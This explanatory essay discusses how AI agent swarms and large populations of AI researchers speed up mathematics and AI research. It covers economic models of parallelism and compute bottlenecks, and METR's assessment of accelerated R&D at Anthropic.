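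Open-ended research can also be divided among agents when they don't have to prove a particular theorem. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave swarms of publicly available coding agents a short description of a field and told them to make useful progress. Within weeks, the agents produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but estimate that a full review would take them months.

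Gains came more slowly in the search for elliptic curves of high rank. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2, and its rank measures how abundant its fractional solutions are. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026). The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

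Many threads can examine different curves independently, so poor coordination probably doesn't explain the modest gain. It is more likely that curves become much rarer with each increase in rank, so a far larger search finds only curves of slightly higher rank. Mathematicians also don't know whether ranks have an upper limit. Finding more curves can raise the record, but proving that a limit exists would require a new argument.

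### What the runs show about parallelism

The table compares four of the efforts. The Euler figures assume that 100 agents each wrote 41 tokens a second for 50 hours, and the October figures use Leech and colleagues' token range. All costs use GPT-6 Astra's price, even for Claude.

| Result | Agents | Output tokens | Cost | Time for one thread at 41 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical October result | 1 | 1 to 20 million | $50 to $1,000 | 7 hours to 6 days |
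| Zeta-function bound | about 60 | 31 million | $1,550 | 9 days |
| Euler equations | nearly 100 | 740 million | $37,000 | 7 months |
| Navier–Stokes | about 10,000 | 130 billion | $6.5 million | 100 years |

OpenAI chose to put 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes, but that doesn't show that the problem needed so many, or that harder problems need larger teams. The company hasn't published a run in which one agent, or a hundred, attempted the problem with the same model and prompts. It also upgraded the model, supplied the Euler result and passed findings between groups, and any of these changes might have made the difference.

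The agents' messages may not have been essential either. The average Navier–Stokes agent wrote 13 million tokens, which is within the range for a single October result. In terms of tokens, the run was like giving one problem to 10,000 October agents. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of solving it alone, there would have been a 63 percent chance that at least one succeeded without any communication. OpenAI's researchers, who saw the run firsthand, evidently thought that sharing findings helped, but one success isn't enough to separate the effect of sharing from the effect of many attempts.

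The runs support reading 1, that parallel threads produce the same results sooner, most clearly for formalisation. The zeta-function bound probably fits this reading too, since one thread could have written as much in nine days.

Navier–Stokes is the best candidate for reading 2, a result that one thread could reach only in an impractical time. One thread would have needed a century to write as many tokens as the agents did. However, the agents must have spent many of those tokens on dead ends and on rediscovering one another's findings, and a single agent with good notes could have avoided some of the repetition. It would have taken a year if it needed 1 percent of the tokens, or five weeks if it needed 0.1 percent, in which case the result would fall under reading 1.

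None of the runs establishes reading 3, because no single agent received as many tokens as the team and then stopped making progress. That test would take a century at normal speed for Navier–Stokes, but for the zeta-function bound it would take nine days and cost perhaps a few thousand dollars. Anthropic would have to use the same model as in August and cut it off from the internet, since the proof is now public. If the single agent found the bound, that would show the subagents had only saved time. If several such agents failed, even with many times the tokens and with notes that let them restart from their own findings, the case for reading 3 would be much stronger.

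## What a large population of AI researchers could add

The mathematics runs each targeted particular theorems. A company with millions of threads could also use them across a whole field, such as medicine or AI research, where thousands of questions are open at once and most answers raise new ones. Economists have an equation for how quickly a field advances as more people work in it, and forecasters now apply it to AI researchers.

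### The research equation

Let *A* be the level of technology in a field, such as how efficiently AI software uses its hardware, and let *R* be the number of researchers. The growth rate of *A* is

*g* = *θ* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−*β*)

Here *θ* is a constant, and *β* measures how much harder discoveries become as the field advances. The parallelisation exponent, *λ*, determines how much adding researchers speeds up progress. It is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work, have to wait for one another's results and tend to take the most promising projects first.

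If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast, since 100^0.5 is 10. The table shows the speedup for other values.

| λ | 100 times as many researchers | 10,000 times as many | 1,000,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 16 | 63 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 25 | 630 | 16,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

These are the immediate gains. If *β* is above zero, the speed-up fades as the easier discoveries run out, unless the number of researchers keeps growing.

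The equation has no ceiling like the one in Amdahl's law, because a field always has other projects to work on. It may still overestimate what copies of one model could add. In several experiments on voting and debate, the effective number of copies levelled off as more were added, and if all the copies overlook the same promising idea, adding more of them won't help the field find it.

### Speed and numbers

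If all the researchers in a field, and everything they wait for, became twice as fast, progress would also be twice as fast, because the same duplicated work and the same chains of dependent steps would take half the time. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers instead makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, and it takes a hundredfold increase in their number to match a tenfold increase in speed.

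In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt measures AI's help to a company as an equivalent speedup of its technical staff. A fourfold "serial labor acceleration" means that AI helps as much as if those staff did four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models had reached that level.

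An operator can trade numbers for speed on the same chips. By Steinhardt's rule of thumb, one copy running *k*² times as fast replaces *k*³ ordinary copies. In the research equation, this changes the rate of progress by a factor of

*k*² / *k*^(3λ) = *k*^(2 − 3λ)

so fewer, faster threads are better if λ is below two thirds, and more, slower ones are better if it is above. With *k* at 5, the fast threads make progress 2.2 times as fast if λ is 0.5, but only about half as fast if λ is 0.8. The best way to run a swarm of researchers therefore depends on a number that nobody has measured well.

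### How well λ is known

We can learn almost nothing about λ from steady growth alone. Suppose the number of researchers in a field rises by 4 percent a year while its technology improves by a constant 2 percent. For *g* to stay constant, *R*^λ must grow as fast as *A*^*β*, so λ × 4 must equal *β* × 2. This holds if λ is 1 and *β* is 2, or if λ is 0.5 and *β* is 1. Both pairs fit the past equally well, but a sudden hundredfold increase in researchers would speed up progress a hundredfold if λ is 1 and only tenfold if λ is 0.5. Economists often set λ to 1 for convenience, which assumes no duplication.

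Even the rate of progress in AI research is uncertain. Relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates of software progress by close to a factor of ten, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

If speed grows as the number of agents to the power λ, the Agensh teams' times on pandoc give a rough estimate of λ for copies of one model. The time to pass 30 percent of the tests fell from 90 minutes with 8 agents to 60 with 32 and 30 with 128. The increase from 8 to 32 agents implies a λ of about 0.3, and the increase from 32 to 128 implies 0.5. The true values could be higher, because many agents in the largest team had not yet started. Rebuilding one program also offers fewer separate projects than a field of research does.

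Evidence from human teams needs some adjustment before it applies to copies of a model. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers take up their colleagues' time while they learn the project, and each one adds to the number of people who have to keep one another informed. A model needs much less time to learn the project, because an operator can duplicate a thread that already has it in context and the copy can start work at once. However, the copies still need a lot of time and computation to keep one another informed.

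Two other differences between copies of a model and human researchers affect λ. A field that expands quickly may have to hire less able people, whereas every copy of a model is equally able, which suggests a higher λ for copies. But copies also tend to miss the same things, while new human colleagues bring their own training and ideas, which suggests a lower λ for copies.

### Experiments as a second input

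The research equation counts only researchers, but an AI researcher finds out whether an idea works by training and testing models, which takes computing power. Economists describe output that depends on two inputs with a formula that lets one partly replace the other. With *L* for the amount of research thinking and *K* for the computing power available for experiments, the speed of progress is

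*Y* = (*a* × *K*^*η* + (1 − *a*) × *L*^*η*)^(1/*η*)

Both inputs are 1 today, and *a* is the weight on computing. The parameter *η* determines how easily thinking replaces experiments. When *η* is negative, *L*^*η* shrinks towards zero as thinking becomes abundant, and if *K* stays at 1, the speed approaches a ceiling of *a*^(1/*η*). When *η* is 0, the formula becomes *K*^*a* × *L*^(1 − *a*), which has no ceiling. The table gives the speed of progress relative to today when *a* is one half and computing stays fixed.

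| *η* | 100 times as much thinking | 1,000,000 times as much | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |

If λ is 0.5, 10,000 times as many copies of an AI researcher would produce only 100 times as much effective thinking. If η is also −0.4, that 10,000-fold increase would make progress about four times as fast.

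Greenblatt uses a version with no ceiling, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. To double progress through labour alone, a company would need 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, times as much labour. Thomas Kwa guessed the same figure in a July 2026 note from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, though others at METR disagree with the note. Neither exponent comes from an experiment. With a λ of 0.5, a hundred times as many copies would make progress about 3.5 times as fast in Greenblatt's version, compared with ten times as fast under the research equation alone.

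### Will a shortage of computing hold AI research back?

The dispute matters most for a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without additional hardware. Epoch AI argued that a shortage of computing power could stop such an explosion early. It said no good estimate of *η* exists for AI research, so it looked to other industries. In US manufacturing, the economists Oberfield and Raval found an elasticity of substitution between labour and capital of 0.7. The elasticity equals 1/(1 − *η*), so *η* is about −0.4. In the table above, that value limits progress to less than six times its present speed. Ideas also get harder to find, so once researchers are making the best possible use of their chips, each advance needs more experiments than the last and progress slows.

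Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) responds to this argument. Estimates of *η* typically come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would raise the amount of thinking by many factors of ten. The estimates also tend to cover short periods. Over longer periods, firms find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have, and *η* comes out nearer to zero. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

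A second reply is that research needs experiments, and computing power is only a means to run them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can object that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest training runs. Forethought answers that algorithms have kept improving over the past decade, even though training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips and the world has therefore been able to run fewer and fewer of these experiments.

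Epoch AI's later work suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of changes that help more as training runs get larger. Researchers who could run only small experiments might miss or underrate these changes. But the work also suggests that most software progress might be due to better data, and a large population of agents could probably write, check and filter a lot of data without large experiments.

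Forethought's argument from ability gives less support to the case for many threads. It argues that the economic estimates measure what happens when a firm hires more workers, not better ones, and that research depends heavily on talent. Eight AI researchers, asked how much faster AI would progress if everyone in the field were as good as the best employee instead of the median one, gave a median guess of six times. The argument may well be right, but it supports building better models. Running more copies of the same model is much closer to hiring more workers, which the economic estimates cover.

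Forethought also finds the ceilings themselves implausible. A limit below ten times the present speed would mean that trillions of brilliant researchers could not speed up software progress tenfold, even though they could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, test ideas on smaller models and optimise every part of the code. Forethought concludes that *η* most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that AI software improves enough within a year to match a 100,000-fold increase in training computation. That conclusion rests on judgement and conversations with AI researchers, so it is no more reliable than the estimate from manufacturing.

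The two sides disagree less about the near future than about the effect of very large increases in thinking. In the table, a hundredfold increase in thinking makes progress 4 times as fast at Epoch AI's value and 6 to 10 times as fast in Forethought's range. A millionfold increase makes it 6 times as fast at Epoch AI's value and 24 to 1,000 times as fast in Forethought's range. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues for testing the question directly. Records of what AI companies spend on staff and chips are hard to use, partly because the companies pay employees largely in shares that have risen sharply in value and get some of their computing through partnerships instead of at market prices.

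AI researchers also differ from human ones in needing the same chips as their experiments. Suppose a company uses a fraction *x* of its research chips to run AI researchers, who do all the thinking, and the rest for experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, progress is proportional to

*x*^(0.55λ) × (1 − *x*)^0.45

Research is fastest when *x* equals 0.55λ / (0.55λ + 0.45), which is 55 percent if λ is 1 and 38 percent if λ is 0.5. Past that point, adding another thread slows research, because the experiment it displaces would have contributed more than the extra thinking does.

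### Limits outside the data centre

Research in most fields needs more than computers. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei lists factors that limit how much extra intelligence can help. Experiments on cells, animals and materials take time, and each often depends on the one before. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have many ideas but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are so chaotic that even a superb mind could predict them only slightly further ahead than is possible now. Laws, clinical trials and people's habits slow change, and physical limits such as the speed of light can't be exceeded.

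Adding more threads helps with some of these limits more than others. A trial that has to follow patients for five years takes five years no matter how many agents design it, but agents could plan a thousand trials at once if laboratories, patients and money were available. Agents might also find a laboratory test that predicts the trial's result within a week. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways like this around many obstacles over time, though never around physical law. He predicts that millions of genius-level AIs could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, a tenfold speed-up.

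Anthropic has since given examples of things that even self-improving AI could not speed up. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, they include learning what a drug does over decades of use and holding an election earlier than a constitution allows. Such limits affect AI research less than they affect medicine, because most AI experiments run on computers. A large population of AI researchers should therefore make a difference in AI research first.

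### The measured acceleration at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks measure a model's ability but can't show how much it speeds up the development of the next one. The best evidence from inside a company is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, METR's staff studied internal data, including scores of unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews with employees.

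They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. Scores on the company's combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8). The doubling surprised many people who follow the subject. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

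METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80 percent of the present acceleration to the use of AI, though this estimate is very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the share below 50 percent. Tadepalli argues that once AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing for experiments, and that this extra computing deserves part of the credit. If labour and experimental computing both doubled, labour would account for 55 percent of the resulting growth under Greenblatt's formula, and computing for the rest. METR's finding about training computation doesn't rule this out, since a company can expand its experiments without making its largest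 training runs grow any faster.

Anthropic's employees believe the effect on their own work is far larger. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those using its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these informal poll answers as very weak evidence. Greenblatt's formula implies that a true twelvefold increase in research labour would make progress almost four times as fast, which is above METR's whole range.

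Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts as a way to avoid giving competitors a roadmap. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to say exactly how much. The doubling may be an overestimate, because the index favours tasks that are easy to check and Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. It may also be an underestimate, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months.

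METR saw no significant bottleneck, in computing for experiments or anything else, that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. Its view changed several times during the study, so it holds this conclusion loosely. The finding is mild evidence for Forethought's side of the dispute, but it doesn't test the case Epoch AI had in mind, in which the amount of thinking rises sharply while the number of chips stays the same.

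### Thirty thousand agents

Anthropic publishes its own measure of how much research its models do, on a scale from 0, for no AI involvement, to 5, for AI that works without human involvement. At level 4, where Claude "leads", the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26 percent of the company's AI research and development had reached this level by August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, and none of the work measured was at level 5. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

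The share of research tasks that AI leads is a different measure from how much AI speeds up research. If Claude leads a quarter of the tasks but people still decide which experiments to run, and wait for the same chips to run them, progress may hardly change. But a single good suggestion from Claude on a task that a person leads could save months.

The number of agents is also hard to interpret. Ten thousand agents working on Navier–Stokes had a common goal, whereas Anthropic's 30,000 presumably served many employees on many unrelated tasks. The company hasn't said how much slower its research would be with 3,000. During the same months, its models became more capable, it ran more of them, and its staff learned to use them better, so any of these changes could explain much of the acceleration. To isolate the effect of the number of agents, the company would have to give similar research groups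 the same model and the same computing power for experiments, but different numbers of agents.

If AI's help with research caused all of METR's doubling, the doubling corresponds to 3.5 times as much research labour by Greenblatt's formula. Everyone working 3.5 times as fast would have that effect, as would about 12 times as many equally able researchers if λ is 0.5. The benchmark scores are consistent with both, but employees told METR in interviews that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and much less by working on its own, which favours the first.
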